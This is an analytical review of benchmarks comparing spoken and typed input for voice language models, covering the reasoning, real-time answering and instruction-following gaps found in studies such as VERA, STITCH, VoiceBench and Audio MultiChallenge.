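The best recent comparison of spoken and typed conversations is *Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* (2026), which tests models on 354 conversations in ten languages. To answer correctly, a model has to remember earlier details, follow earlier instructions or notice that the speaker has changed their mind. The text version is a transcript that keeps the speaker's hesitations and corrections. The English speech comes from recordings of people, and the speech in the other nine languages is synthetic. A reply counts as correct only if it meets every criterion for that conversation.

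| Model | Text, ten languages | Speech, ten languages | Gap | Gap in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 Omni | 60.9 | 60.2 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.5 Omni | 40.1 | 38.1 | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Doubao Seed Lite | 48.4 | 42.4 | 6.1 | −0.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 57.0 | 50.0 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.0 | 54.4 | 8.6 | 2.8 |
| Muse-Spark 1.2 | 64.0 | 32.4 | 31.6 | 24.9 |

Qwen3.8 Omni does almost equally well on spoken and typed questions, and its speech score is the highest of the six. Meta's Muse-Spark has the best text score and the worst speech score, so even in late 2026 a strong text model can have a very large gap between the two. The gap also varies by language, with Gemini 3.1 Pro losing 2.8 points in English and 14.7 in Chinese.

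Qwen3.8 missed about 12 percent of the memory criteria with audio that it met with the transcript, but gains elsewhere offset these losses.

Muse-Spark's losses resemble the trouble with the lying puzzles. When the researchers replaced the earlier spoken turns with Muse-Spark's own transcripts, its score rose from 32.4 to 52.5. Replacing only the latest turn raised it to 38.6, and replacing every turn raised it to 58.6. The model can evidently transcribe the speech well enough to answer, but it makes poor use of the same words when they are left as audio. Since there are several earlier turns and only one latest turn, the comparison doesn't show whether the earlier turns matter more because they are older or because they contain more audio.

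Two other comparisons also favour recent closed models, although neither tests hard reasoning. *IHBench* (2026) tests, in English, whether a voice agent can resume a task after the user interrupts. Audio and transcript scores differed by no more than two points for six configurations of Google's Gemini. Nine configurations of open models, including Qwen3-Omni, scored about eight points lower with audio on average. In *Benchmarking LLMs on the Massive Sound Embedding Benchmark (MSEB)* (2026), a team at Google asked models to identify what a speaker wanted. Scores were lower with audio than with a correct transcript, by 3.5 points for Gemini 3 Flash, 5.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 9.7 for GPT-4o's audio model.

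These comparisons don't cover OpenAI's newer voice models. *IHBench* left them out because they don't accept text-only input, so their spoken and typed results can't be compared. The average gap has shrunk for the best models, but it is unknown whether the most dramatic failure has gone away, because none of these comparisons includes anything like the lying puzzles.

### A general weakness or a few specific ones?

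Hsu and colleagues argue that entity binding is the main cause of the gap in complex reasoning and that other kinds of reasoning hold up when the question is spoken. Their baseline results support this, but a gap can only appear on tasks the model can do in text. Qwen scored 52.8 percent on the typed navigation puzzles and 56.4 percent on the typed sports ones, barely above the 50 percent expected from guessing, so its accuracy had little room to fall when the questions were spoken.

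The study contains the data to check this. For the other three types, the team wrote control prompts that also asked for structured reasoning, such as sorting adjectives by type or tracking coordinates. These raised the text scores a great deal, and new gaps appeared. The table gives the gap in points before and after, with negative numbers where speech did better:

| Puzzle type | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Phi, before | Phi, after |
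|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective order | −1.2 | 20.8 | 5.2 | 22.4 |
| Navigation | −5.2 | 0.4 | −1.2 | 15.6 |
| Sports | 0.8 | 16.0 | 7.6 | 9.6 |
| Who is lying | 34.0 | 26.4 | 40.8 | 12.0 |
| All four | 7.1 | 15.9 | 13.1 | 14.9 |

Once the models reasoned properly with text, the loss was no longer limited to the lying puzzles. Phi now had larger gaps on adjective order and navigation. Qwen's overall gap more than doubled because its text score improved more than its speech score, which rose from 59.9 to 68.4.

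The prompts helped speech more than text only on the lying puzzles, which Hsu and colleagues take as a sign of a speech-specific problem. But text scores on those puzzles started at 87 and 92 percent, so they had little room to rise.

The navigation results are the best evidence for their view. With the control prompt, Qwen scored 80.8 percent with text and 80.4 percent with speech, so it can carry out a long series of steps from audio when it has only one position to track. Phi could not, which makes it hard to generalise from either model.

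Written reasoning can even lower accuracy. Qwen's score on spoken adjective puzzles fell from 73.2 to 62.4 with the control prompt, while its text score rose. *PolySpeech-100* (2026), a test of speech understanding in more than 100 languages and dialects, also found that asking models to reason in writing could make them worse. In a sample of failures from four models, including Qwen2.5-Omni, over 85 percent of the errors occurred in the reasoning, after the model had correctly quoted what it heard.

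Accuracy also falls on tasks that don't involve characters. Wang and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter Phi model on VoiceBench's knowledge questions, and it scored 72.15 percent with text and 54.81 percent with speech. On OpenBookQA, which asks about elementary science, its score fell from 84.62 to 71.65 percent. Qwen2.5-Omni lost 6.4 points on the knowledge questions and 3.3 on OpenBookQA. Phi seems to lose accuracy across tasks when questions are spoken, while Qwen's losses depend much more on the task.

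In mathematics, the loss grows with the level of the question. Cui and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Omni on spoken questions with its backbone on typed ones. The backbone scored between 80 and 82 percent on elementary, high-school and college questions, while the speech model scored 74.3, 62.6 and 47.8 percent respectively. The college result is rough because it comes from only 46 questions, and the limit on reply length may account for some of the loss. Still, confusion about who said what does not easily explain a loss that rises from 8 points on elementary questions to 19 on high-school ones.

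Technical vocabulary adds a separate problem, because models often mishear it. *S3-Bench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested voice models on spoken college-level science questions. When transcribing, even the best open model got 36 percent of the specialist terms wrong, although it got fewer than 10 percent of all words wrong.

Models lose little accuracy on spoken questions when they can answer almost directly from a fact they know. The loss tends to grow when they must remember several details from the audio and reason about them. The lying puzzles are an extreme case because losing one detail is enough to reverse the answer. These results fit neither a uniform loss of reasoning nor a single fault in tracking people.

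## Does having to answer aloud in real time cost more accuracy?

Most of the accuracy results so far come from written replies. A voice assistant also has to speak, and it has to start soon after the user stops talking.

There is a good argument that having to answer aloud in real time makes reasoning harder. A language model generates each token from the ones before it, so it does better if it writes out the steps before answering. If a user asks when a train will arrive that leaves at 9:40 and travels for two hours and 35 minutes, the model can first write "9:40 plus two hours is 11:40, plus 35 minutes is 12:15." An assistant that starts with "It arrives at eleven" has stated the hour before adding the minutes. It can correct itself, but the listener has already heard a wrong time. It also can't work out the answer in silence for long, because a long pause sounds like a dropped call.

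Text models don't erase their mistakes either, but the user doesn't have to sit through their working.

In *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) compare writing an answer to drafting and speaking one to performing live. They built a benchmark, VERA, to measure how much accuracy models lose when they have to answer aloud in real time. They released it in September 2025 and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

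### What VERA found

VERA has 2,931 questions in five tracks, selected from about 22,000 items in existing text benchmarks. Language models screened out questions that needed a diagram or had too many details to remember, then rewrote the rest so a synthesiser could read them aloud. The maths questions come from AIME, an American school competition, and their audio lasts 44 seconds on average. For the long-context questions, the model being tested hears a short request about a document of up to 100,000 characters, which it receives as text.

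Lin and colleagues tested 12 voice systems. GPT-4o marked transcripts of the spoken replies, and its marks matched those of human markers on 97.8 percent of a sample of 1,000 answers from all the models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for OpenAI's voice model, three text baselines and LiveAnswer, a cascade the team built. In LiveAnswer, GPT-5 does the reasoning and a faster model, Llama 3.3, turns that reasoning into a reply to be spoken.

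| Track | Questions | GPT-realtime, voice | LiveAnswer, cascade | GPT-4o, text | GPT-5 low effort, text | GPT-5 high effort, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 115 | 6.1 | 59.1 | 10.4 | 74.8 | 63.5 |
| Web research | 1,107 | 0.8 | 13.0 | 0.8 | 12.3 | 16.4 |
| Graduate science | 161 | 13.0 | 31.7 | 21.7 | 42.2 | 50.3 |
| Long context | 548 | 9.3 | 0.2 | 12.2 | 80.8 | 90.5 |
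| Factual recall | 1,000 | 27.4 | 31.0 | 37.5 | 48.3 | 49.5 |
| Average of tracks | | 11.3 | 27.0 | 16.5 | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| Seconds to first response | | 2.69 | 10.50 | 1.04 | 4.54 | 35.9 |

The study's headline comparisons between text and voice are 74.8 percent against 6.1 on maths, and 54.0 against 11.3 on average. The text scores come from GPT-5 at low effort for maths and at high effort for the average. GPT-5 got 13 fewer maths questions right at high effort than at low effort, which is odd because more reasoning usually helps with competition problems. A limit on time or length, or some other factor besides ability, may have affected these scores.

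### A stronger model on the text side

GPT-5 is a much stronger model than GPT-realtime, and it reasons before it answers. GPT-4o, an older text model that answers directly, did almost as badly as GPT-realtime. On maths, GPT-4o got 12 of the 115 questions right and GPT-realtime got 7. That difference could be due to chance, even if GPT-4o solved every question that GPT-realtime did.

Most of the average gap between GPT-realtime and GPT-5 also exists between GPT-4o and GPT-5, which are both text models. GPT-realtime scored 40.4 points below GPT-5 at low effort, and GPT-4o scored 35.2 points below it, only 5.2 points above GPT-realtime. Unlike GPT-realtime, GPT-4o could search the web, which may explain why the biggest difference between them, ten points, is on factual recall. The 5.2-point gap is a better guide to the effect of voice than the 40.4-point gap, but it isn't a clean measure because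 GPT-4o isn't necessarily the backbone of GPT-realtime.

Lin and colleagues deliberately avoided comparing a voice model with itself. They argue that such a model is built for quick replies even when it receives text, so the comparison would mix the effect of speech with the effect of having to be quick. That worry is reasonable, but their baseline introduces differences in model strength and web search. They acknowledge that, with such different commercial systems, they "cannot isolate the causal impact of modality alone". They still conclude that the gap points to a fundamental constraint in streaming architectures, which their data can't establish.

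The gap appears in all the voice systems, which is part of the argument that answering aloud in real time lowers accuracy. However, eight of the 11 maths results for systems other than the cascade are exactly zero. Most of those systems are small open models, and many would probably fail competition maths in writing too. Qwen2-Audio averaged 1.4 percent across the tracks, and the need to speak can't have caused its failure because it only writes its replies. Qwen2.5-Omni, which speaks, averaged 0.9 percent.

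Google's models are better evidence that answering aloud in real time greatly reduces accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 39.6 percent with text, and its audio version averaged 10.3 percent. Both could search the web, but the text version took almost 27 seconds to start its reply, while the audio version took 0.87 seconds. The 29-point difference therefore combines the effects of spoken input, spoken output and less time to reason with any differences in how Google trained the two versions.

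### Does more thinking time help?

In VERA, no voice system that started its reply within 1.5 seconds averaged more than 11 percent accuracy. Lin and colleagues call this a "real-time reasoning desert". GPT-4o, replying in text within the same limit, scored only 16.5 percent, so the low scores seem to have more to do with answering immediately than with speech. GPT-5 at low effort, also in text, scored 51.7 percent and began its reply less than two seconds later than GPT-realtime did. A spoken version would be somewhat slower, because the first sound takes longer to produce than the first piece of text. Raising GPT-5's effort from low to high added about 31 seconds and only 2.3 points.

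The team argue that thinking time doesn't help voice models. Their evidence comes from Audio Flamingo 3, an open model with an optional thinking mode. Thinking raised its delay from 2.4 to 15.1 seconds, while its average score fell from 1.7 to 1.5 percent. But the model scored zero on maths in both modes. It was probably too weak to answer these questions however long it thought, so we can learn little from it about whether thinking helps.

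They also argue that separating the reasoning from the speaking isn't enough, because LiveAnswer scored 15.7 points below GPT-5 at low effort on maths. But they describe LiveAnswer's GPT-5 as the same model as their text upper bound, which they define elsewhere as GPT-5 at high effort. Compared with GPT-5 at high effort, LiveAnswer scored 4.4 points lower on maths, a difference of five questions. On web research, it scored slightly higher than GPT-5 at low effort.

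LiveAnswer's average is 27 points below that of GPT-5 at high effort, and two-thirds of that gap comes from the long-context track, where the reply has to match a string exactly. The narrating model paraphrased GPT-5's output, so nearly every answer on that track failed. The paraphrasing doesn't show poor reasoning, but it matters to anyone who needs an exact quotation or a booking code read out.

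Speech recognition took 9.7 seconds of the cascade's 10.5-second delay, and a cascade could avoid most of that wait by transcribing while the user is still talking. The full reasoning and synthesis took another 63 seconds on average, though, so a cascade that started speaking quickly would still talk for a long time before giving the answer.

The abstract of the conference version of *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* goes further and states that "every reasonable mitigation fails". That seems inconsistent with the result for a cascade, which raised maths accuracy from GPT-realtime's 6.1 percent to 59.1 percent.

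VERA's error analysis better fits the idea that answering aloud in real time lowers accuracy. GPT-5 sorted the wrong answers into 16 categories. GPT-realtime and Gemini's audio model tended to give fluent but wrong answers, and were less likely than average to leave a question unanswered or go off topic. The cascade more often contradicted itself or added unsupported facts. This suggests that commercial voice models prioritize keeping the conversation going. However, a text model that answers without reasoning can also be fluent and wrong, so the pattern doesn't prove that speech caused the errors.

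### Thinking while the audio plays

Chiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a fairer test in *STITCH*, keeping the model, the spoken question and the spoken reply the same and changing only whether the model could reason first. They trained GLM-4-Voice, an open speech language model with 9 billion parameters, on examples with and without silent written reasoning, so that an instruction could switch the reasoning on or off. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the model scored 37.3 percent without reasoning and 62.2 percent with it.

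The 24.9-point difference comes from a single set of weights, so it can't be due to a stronger model. On three sets of factual questions and one of general requests, the average score hardly changed (56.0 without reasoning and 56.3 with it). Having to answer immediately therefore lowers accuracy a lot on problems with several steps and very little on questions the model can answer from memory. VERA's claim about thinking time doesn't hold for this model.

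However, reasoning first delays the answer. A version that Chiang and colleagues trained to finish all its reasoning before speaking used an average of 360 reasoning tokens per GSM8K problem. At the 80 tokens per second they report for their hardware, that adds 4.5 seconds of silence.

STITCH avoids most of this delay by using the time in which the user is listening. GLM-4-Voice generates its reply in chunks of 13 text tokens and 26 speech tokens, and a decoder turns each chunk into about two seconds of audio. The model needs only half a second to generate the 39 tokens of the next chunk, so it would otherwise be idle for the other second and a half. The number of extra tokens it can generate in that time is

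80 × 2 − 39 = 121

Chiang and colleagues have the model generate 100 tokens of silent reasoning while each chunk of audio plays. The listener hears no break as long as the model finishes the reasoning and the next chunk before the current audio ends.

STITCH has two versions. STITCH-R generates its first 100 reasoning tokens before it speaks, while STITCH-S speaks first and starts reasoning as its first chunk of speech plays. The table compares both with separately trained models that either don't reason or finish reasoning before they speak. The delays are calculated from the token counts at 80 tokens per second and exclude the time needed to process the question and synthesise the sound.

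| Version | GSM8K | Average of five maths sets | Delay before first chunk (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 35.7 | 63.0 | 0.5 s |
| STITCH-S | 56.7 | 78.0 | 0.5 s |
| STITCH-R | 58.7 | 78.7 | 1.7 s |
| All reasoning first | 64.9 | 79.1 | 5.0 s |

STITCH-S kept 72 percent of the benefit of full reasoning on GSM8K without any extra delay, and nearly all of the benefit on the easier sets. People who compared recordings found it as responsive as the model that doesn't reason.

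A model can start answering before it has started thinking. Chiang and colleagues found that the first chunk usually just restates the question, which takes no calculation. By the time the model has to say a number, it has normally worked it out. Only about 5 percent of STITCH-R's spoken replies to GSM8K contained a result that its silent reasoning hadn't already reached.

The spoken answer also depends on the silent reasoning. Replacing STITCH-R's reasoning with that of a stronger text model improved its answers, while using reasoning from a very small model made them worse. GPT-Live similarly passes hard questions to a text model while it keeps talking.

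There are two reasons for caution. Chiang and colleagues scored the text the model generates alongside its speech, and scores were around 3 to 6 percent lower when they transcribed the audio instead. The method also works only if the reasoning fits into the time it takes to speak the reply, and they removed training examples in which it didn't. A typical GSM8K answer from STITCH-R lasts about 11 seconds, which leaves room for nearly 600 reasoning tokens, and the model used 322. A competition problem can need far more reasoning, and its answer may be a single number that takes little time to say.

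The model in *Can Speech LLMs Think while Listening?* (2025) can start reasoning before the user has finished the question. VERA's maths questions last long enough that a model generating 80 tokens per second could produce about 3,500 tokens before the speaker stops. But the last few words of a problem often specify what to find, so early reasoning may be wasted.

*Mini-Omni-Reasoner* (2025) mixes silent and spoken tokens more finely than STITCH does, which risks letting the speech get ahead of the reasoning. Kyutai's *Papers*, a list of the French laboratory's research, describes MoshiRAG, which looks up facts between the first words of a reply and the part that matters. All of these methods depend on the first few seconds of speech containing little information, so they have almost no time to reason or look up facts when a user wants a one-word answer.

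### Reasoning out loud

A model can also reason aloud as part of its spoken answer. *Can Speech LLMs Think while Listening?* compares this with reasoning silently in text on GSM8K, using models based on Moshi. The two were about equally accurate, and with reasoning aloud the reply started as quickly as Moshi's normally does. But the spoken reasoning took 369 tokens on average, compared with 119 for the written reasoning, so the listener waited longer for the final answer.

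*Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud* (2026) reports that its model beat a version that answers directly by an average of 5.4 points on spoken question-answering tests. The model scored nearly as well as a much slower one that finishes its written reasoning before it speaks.

Kyutai's *Voice of Reason*, from September 2026, shows that training can greatly improve this kind of answer. Kyutai started with GLM-4-Voice, the same model that Chiang and colleagues used. It first trained the model on spoken maths problems with worked answers, then used reinforcement learning, which has the model attempt problems and makes successful attempts more likely. Le Fil IA's *Kyutai lance Voice of Reason, un modèle vocal natif* (2026), an AI-written news summary, reports that the first stage used 150,616 problems, and that in the second a large text model judged the attempts without seeing the correct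 answers and agreed with human judges 88 percent of the time.

According to Le Fil IA, accuracy on spoken GSM8K rose from 27.3 percent for the original model to 77.1 percent for the best released version. Kyutai's abstract reports a best "free-form accuracy" of 74.8 percent. The two best results may come from different versions or scoring methods. The version that also uses STITCH-style silent reasoning scored 72 percent when its answers were transcribed from the audio. The scores of 77.1, 74.8 and 72 percent are all well above STITCH-R's 58.7 percent.

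Kyutai also reports a more surprising result: reinforcement learning took the version without silent reasoning past the scores that earlier speech models had reached only with extra reasoning. Its average reply fell from 41.9 seconds to 36.4, so the gain didn't come from talking for longer. The model seems to have learned to work through the problem in its spoken explanation. So a large part of GLM-4-Voice's original weakness came from its training, and speaking in real time doesn't prevent a model from solving problems of this difficulty.

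However, the model's scores on spoken trivia questions fell markedly, and 36 seconds is a long time to listen to the answer to a grade-school problem. The model also still scores below other systems. On the same test, Le Fil IA reports 84.7 percent for Qwen2.5-Omni, 94.6 for Qwen3-Omni and 95.7 for a cascade. But the cascade's text model has 31 billion parameters, more than three times as many as GLM-4-Voice, so this comparison has the same flaw as VERA's.

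### Newer voice models and a nearly saturated test

Commercial voice models have changed a lot since VERA. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2, released in May 2026, lets developers adjust how much it reasons. It scored 96.6 percent on Big Bench Audio, a widely used test of spoken reasoning from the AI evaluation company Artificial Analysis. The test's 1,000 questions come from BIG-Bench Hard and include 250 of the puzzles about lying that Qwen2.5-Omni did so poorly on.

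GPT-Realtime-2 scored 96.6 percent, which means it got 34 questions wrong. Even if all 34 were lying puzzles, it would have solved 216 of the 250, or 86 percent. The recordings differ from those of Hsu and colleagues, but the worst failure in their studies evidently isn't a permanent feature of models that work from speech.

The test can't show much more than that about the best models. If GPT-Realtime-2 answered every question correctly from text, the gap would still be only 3.4 points. Sampling error is about one point either way, and some of the remaining mistakes may come from faulty questions or unclear recordings, so small differences between leading models on this test mean very little.

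A high score also doesn't carry over to harder problems. OpenAI reported 82.8 percent on Big Bench Audio for GPT-realtime in August 2025, but a few weeks later Lin and colleagues measured 6.1 percent for GPT-realtime on the competition maths problems in VERA. Several voice models have come out since GPT-Realtime-2, including GPT-Live in July 2026, Google's Gemini 3.8 Live in September, and Grok Voice 3.0 and Phonic-1 in October. VERA's published results predate all of them, so the 6.1 percent shouldn't be taken as a description of voice assistants in late 2026.

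Newer tests make both the questions and the conversation harder. *SCB* (2026) takes 103 problems from GSM8K and presents each in three ways: as the original problem, as the same facts broken into pieces but spoken in one turn, and as pieces spread over several turns. If a model solves a problem when it hears all the pieces in one turn but fails when they're spread over several, it may have forgotten a piece, misheard a turn or been misled by something it said earlier, but the wording didn't cause the failure.

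GPT-Realtime-2's adjustable reasoning effort makes a more direct test possible. Researchers could give it the same spoken problems at each effort setting and record its accuracy and delay. This would show how much accuracy improves with each extra second of delay within a single model. Asking for written replies at the same settings would then separate the effect of speaking from the effect of answering quickly.

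## Are spoken instructions followed less reliably?

Instruction following here means meeting constraints that a program can check, such as a length limit, a required keyword or an output format, whether or not the answer is correct.

Most tests of this ability build on IFEval, a 2023 set of written requests with constraints of this kind. Its two main scores are prompt-level accuracy, the share of requests in which the model meets every constraint, and instruction-level accuracy, the share of individual constraints it meets. If a model meets one of a request's two constraints, it scores zero for that request on the first measure and half on the second.

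Researchers have adapted IFEval to speech in two ways. In one design, the user speaks the instruction, for example "Name three rivers and don't use any commas." In the other, the user types an instruction about a recording, for example "Transcribe this in capital letters." Only the first design tests whether a model is less likely to follow an instruction because it was spoken. The second tests whether a model that has learned to process sound still follows written instructions.

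### Speaking the instruction

VoiceBench includes 345 IFEval requests. Chen and colleagues gave them to eight systems, both as text and as speech, and checked the written replies. The table shows prompt-level accuracy, in percent, for six of the systems.

| System | Typed | Spoken | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Omni | 45.4 | 10.2 | 35.2 |
| DiVA | 68.7 | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| VITA | 49.0 | 18.1 | 30.9 |
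| Cascade of Whisper and Llama 3.1 | 73.9 | 65.4 | 8.5 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 28.7 | 20.7 | 8.0 |
| Cascade of Whisper and GPT-4o | 77.7 | 73.2 | 4.5 |

All eight systems did worse with spoken instructions than with typed ones. The two missing from the table, Mini-Omni and Mini-Omni2, dropped only three or four points, but their scores with typed instructions were only 13 and 10 percent, so they could not fall much.

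The Llama cascade lost more here than on any of VoiceBench's accuracy-scored question sets, probably because transcription errors can break format rules that depend on exact wording. If the recogniser gets one word of a required closing phrase wrong, the text model can't end its reply correctly. GPT-4o lost about half as much with the same recogniser, so a stronger text model can apparently repair some of these errors.

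LLaMA-Omni shares its backbone with the Llama cascade, so the table also separates the effect of speech training from that of spoken input. Speech training lowered its score on typed requests by 28.5 points, from 73.9 to 45.4, and spoken input lowered it by another 35.2. Such large losses weren't universal, even in 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio, which Chen and colleagues could test only with speech, scored 74.9 percent, about the same as the GPT-4o cascade.

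### Noise, accents and changes of mind

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) present a larger test, SpeechInstructBench, in *InSerter*. They kept 432 English IFEval requests that suit speech and synthesised each in a clean version and several harder ones, with background noise, 13 regional accents, different emotions and voices, or hesitations such as "um" and false starts. The table shows prompt-level accuracy for six models, again with written replies. InSerter is the team's own model, trained to narrow the gap.

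| Model | Typed | Spoken, clean | Noise | Accents | Emotions and voices | Hesitations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiVA | 66.1 | 27.6 | 26.3 | 26.5 | 28.0 | 19.2 |
| Megrez | 59.3 | 19.5 | 17.5 | 18.3 | 19.0 | 19.3 |
| InSerter | 42.6 | 39.8 | 37.6 | 37.3 | 35.8 | 36.4 |
| BLSP | 31.9 | 15.0 | 13.8 | 13.3 | 13.7 | 13.1 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 28.6 | 19.8 | 18.2 | 18.6 | 20.7 | 15.2 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 25.7 | 18.3 | 17.3 | 20.4 | 20.0 | 18.8 |
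| Average | 42.4 | 23.3 | 21.8 | 22.4 | 22.9 | 20.3 |

Scores fall by 19 points on average when requests are given in clean speech instead of typed. Compared with clean speech, noise lowers scores by another 1.6 points, accents by 0.9, emotions and voices by 0.5, and hesitations by 3.0. Most of the loss therefore occurs even when the speech is clean.

Low scores may hide some of the effect of the harder conditions, though, because they leave less room for a drop. InSerter, which started with the highest score, dropped by two to four points in each of them. Hesitations also lowered DiVA's score by 8.5 points. There is no typed version of the hesitant requests, so part of that drop may come from the extra words rather than the sound.

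The results for clean speech are close to those in VoiceBench. DiVA lost 34 points in VoiceBench and 38 here, and Qwen2-Audio lost 8 and 9. The two teams used different speech synthesisers but the same IFEval requests, so their agreement is a check on the recordings more than on the choice of instructions.

English accents made little difference. InSerter's scores ranged from 34.4 percent with a Nigerian accent to 39.8 percent with Hong Kong and Filipino accents. Regional speech made much more difference in Chinese, where InSerter scored 32.7 percent with standard speech, 24.3 percent with Cantonese and 16.9 percent with Wu, which is spoken around Shanghai. The accents were all synthetic. When Chen and colleagues compared real and synthetic accents on other questions, the real ones lowered scores more, so the English results probably understate the effect of accents.

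SpeechInstructBench also has 250 English requests in which the user changes their mind, such as "Write a funny joke. Oh no, it should be a heartwarming short story." GPT-4o judged whether each reply followed the corrected request. Qwen2-Audio's replies did so 76.7 percent of the time when the request was typed and 48.6 percent when it was spoken. DiVA fell from 87.5 to 58.9 percent and Megrez from 88.9 to 55.1. GLM-4-Voice did almost equally well with both, at around 78 percent, as did InSerter, at around 81. The typed requests contain the same corrections, so the first three models can handle a change of mind but often fail to when it is spoken.

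A second score seems to count replies that followed the withdrawn request. Wang, Xu and colleagues define it as the rate of successful correction, but they treat lower values as better, and their instructions to GPT-4o are also consistent with counting failures. Qwen2-Audio scored 25.3 percent with typed requests and 37.5 percent with spoken ones.

InSerter's gap was small on some instructions but larger on open-ended ones, such as answering in the style of Shakespeare. On those, it scored 49.2 percent with typed instructions and 40.9 percent with spoken ones.

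Those instructions were all synthesised speech. *Do What I Say* (Züfle, Papi and colleagues, 2026) uses instructions recorded by people, such as "Summarise this meeting", for nine tasks in 11 languages. The material to be summarised, translated or transcribed stays the same whether the instruction is spoken or typed. The study measures how well the model does the task, which is a looser test of instruction-following than checking specific constraints but closer to what a user wants.

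Typed instructions worked better when the output was text. Phi-4-Multimodal's word error rate for transcription was 17 percent with typed instructions and 332 percent with spoken ones. A rate that high means the model mostly added words that weren't in the recording, so it evidently wasn't transcribing. Qwen2.5-Omni's rate rose only from 12.6 to 17.1 percent, and its summaries were nearly as good with spoken instructions as with typed ones. When the output was speech, Qwen2.5-Omni did equally well with both kinds of instruction.

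Züfle and colleagues attribute the losses to the models rather than the recordings, because Whisper got only 12.7 percent of the words in the instructions wrong overall. But it got 26 percent wrong in Dutch, one of the languages with the largest losses, so unclear recordings may explain part of the loss there.

### Typing an instruction about a recording

*Speech-IFEval* (Lu, Kuan and Lee, 2025) tested the second design. It took typed questions about recordings and added constraints unrelated to the sound. For questions with a definite answer, the model might have to use capital letters, start or end with a given phrase, wrap the reply in quotation marks or produce JSON, a structured data format. For creative tasks, it had to use bullet points, include a keyword or reach a minimum length. For a third group of questions, it had to reason step by step. The instruction-following rate is the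 average over these three groups.

To measure the effect of speech training, Lu and colleagues gave each model's backbone the same instructions, with a transcript and labels for the speaker's gender and emotion instead of the recording.

| Speech model | Following rate | Backbone's following rate | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTU-AS | 29.2 | 64.7 | 54.9% |
| SALMONN | 36.9 | 74.1 | 50.2% |
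| BLSP-emo | 60.2 | 73.3 | 17.9% |
| DiVA | 76.1 | 92.5 | 17.7% |
| DeSTA2 | 89.2 | 92.5 | 3.6% |

They call the relative loss the "forgetting rate", after catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities when it trains on new data. Forgetting is a likely cause, but the comparison changes the input as well as the model, because only the speech models had to process a recording. Giving the speech models the transcripts the backbones received would show how much of the loss remains without audio.

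Adding a constraint can also make answers less accurate. When Lu and colleagues added a format rule to the instructions, Qwen2-Audio's accuracy at identifying speakers' emotions fell from 67.5 to 39.5 percent. DeSTA2's accuracy fell less, from 64.5 to 58.5 percent.

Comparing VoiceBench and Speech-IFEval results helps show whether a model struggles with spoken instructions in particular or with instructions in general. DiVA struggles mainly with spoken instructions. It met 76 percent of constraints both in VoiceBench's typed requests and in Speech-IFEval's typed instructions about recordings, but only 43 percent when VoiceBench's requests were spoken. Qwen2-Audio follows instructions poorly in any form, meeting 38 percent of VoiceBench's typed constraints, 47 percent of those in Speech-IFEval and 32 percent of the spoken ones. The comparison is rough because the constraints differ between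 the tests, but the contrast between the two models is large.

*IFEval-Audio* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also uses typed instructions about recordings, and it checks the content of each reply as well as its form. On requests for formats such as JSON, GPT-4o's audio model used the right format 92 percent of the time, but got both format and content right only 66 percent of the time. Length limits were the hardest constraint, and the best model met only half of them.

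*ISA-Bench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) varies an instruction's wording, required format and number of tasks. It counts a correct answer in the wrong format as no answer. Every model tested on combined tasks did worse on them than on the same tasks given one at a time. Gemini 2.5 Pro handled most rewordings and formats well but often failed to produce valid JSON.

Li and colleagues report that the best models reach only about half of the maximum score. This makes the models look worse than they are, because the score is the area a model covers on a radar chart, and area grows with the square of the scores on the axes. A model that scored 71 percent on every axis would cover about half the chart.

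### Keeping to an instruction through a conversation

A user may ask for short answers at the start of a call and expect them to stay short. *Audio MultiChallenge* (Gosai, Vuong and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 452 unscripted conversations that 47 people recorded for Scale AI, a company that produces training data and tests. Each conversation has three to eight turns. The model receives the user's turns as audio and the assistant's earlier turns as text. Another model, o4-mini, marks only the final reply, which must meet every criterion on a list to pass.

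One hundred and twenty of the conversations test instruction retention. The others test whether a model remembers details, stays consistent and handles corrections, so the overall score measures more than instruction following. Every model did worse with conditional rules, such as changing the format only after the user says a certain phrase, than with rules that always apply.

The test is artificially easy because the earlier assistant turns already obey the user's rules, which gives the model examples to copy. Gosai and colleagues suggest this is why instruction retention held steady or even improved in conversations with more audio. In a real call, a model that broke a rule once would have its own mistake as an example.

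In another way, the test is artificially hard. The speakers talked to either GPT-4o Audio Preview or Gemini 2.5 Pro until the model failed. This selects for conversations that those two models handle badly, so their scores probably understate how well they do in ordinary use.

In Scale AI's article about Audio MultiChallenge, Siegel writes that text models maintain constraints well, unlike audio models. The test can't show this because it has no matched text condition. In the closest comparison, Gosai and colleagues gave three Gemini models Whisper transcripts of 385 conversations that don't depend on sounds or interruptions. Gemini 3 Pro passed 55.6 percent with audio and 49.9 percent with transcripts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 47.5 and 45.2 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with thinking on, did better with transcripts, passing 45.7 percent compared with 41.6 percent with audio. The transcripts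 contain recognition errors, so they are a weaker baseline than the speakers' exact words.

The ten-language benchmark in *Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* adds the missing condition for 354 of these conversations. However, only 95 of them test instruction retention, and the benchmark's overall gaps combine all four abilities.

### Background sounds and real voices

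Some memory questions in Audio MultiChallenge depend on a sound. For example, a user might mention plans to go out while heavy rain is audible, then later ask what to wear. On the 42 conversations like this, models met 36.5 percent fewer criteria, in relative terms, than on questions about things the user had said. This isn't a speech–text gap, because a typed version would leave out the rain. Gosai and colleagues think the models often fail to notice the sound, because they fail even on short clips.

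A transcript can sometimes make up for missing audio. On 67 conversations with audio cues or interruptions, GPT-5 passed 35.8 percent using only transcripts, compared with 19.4 percent for GPT-Realtime using the audio.

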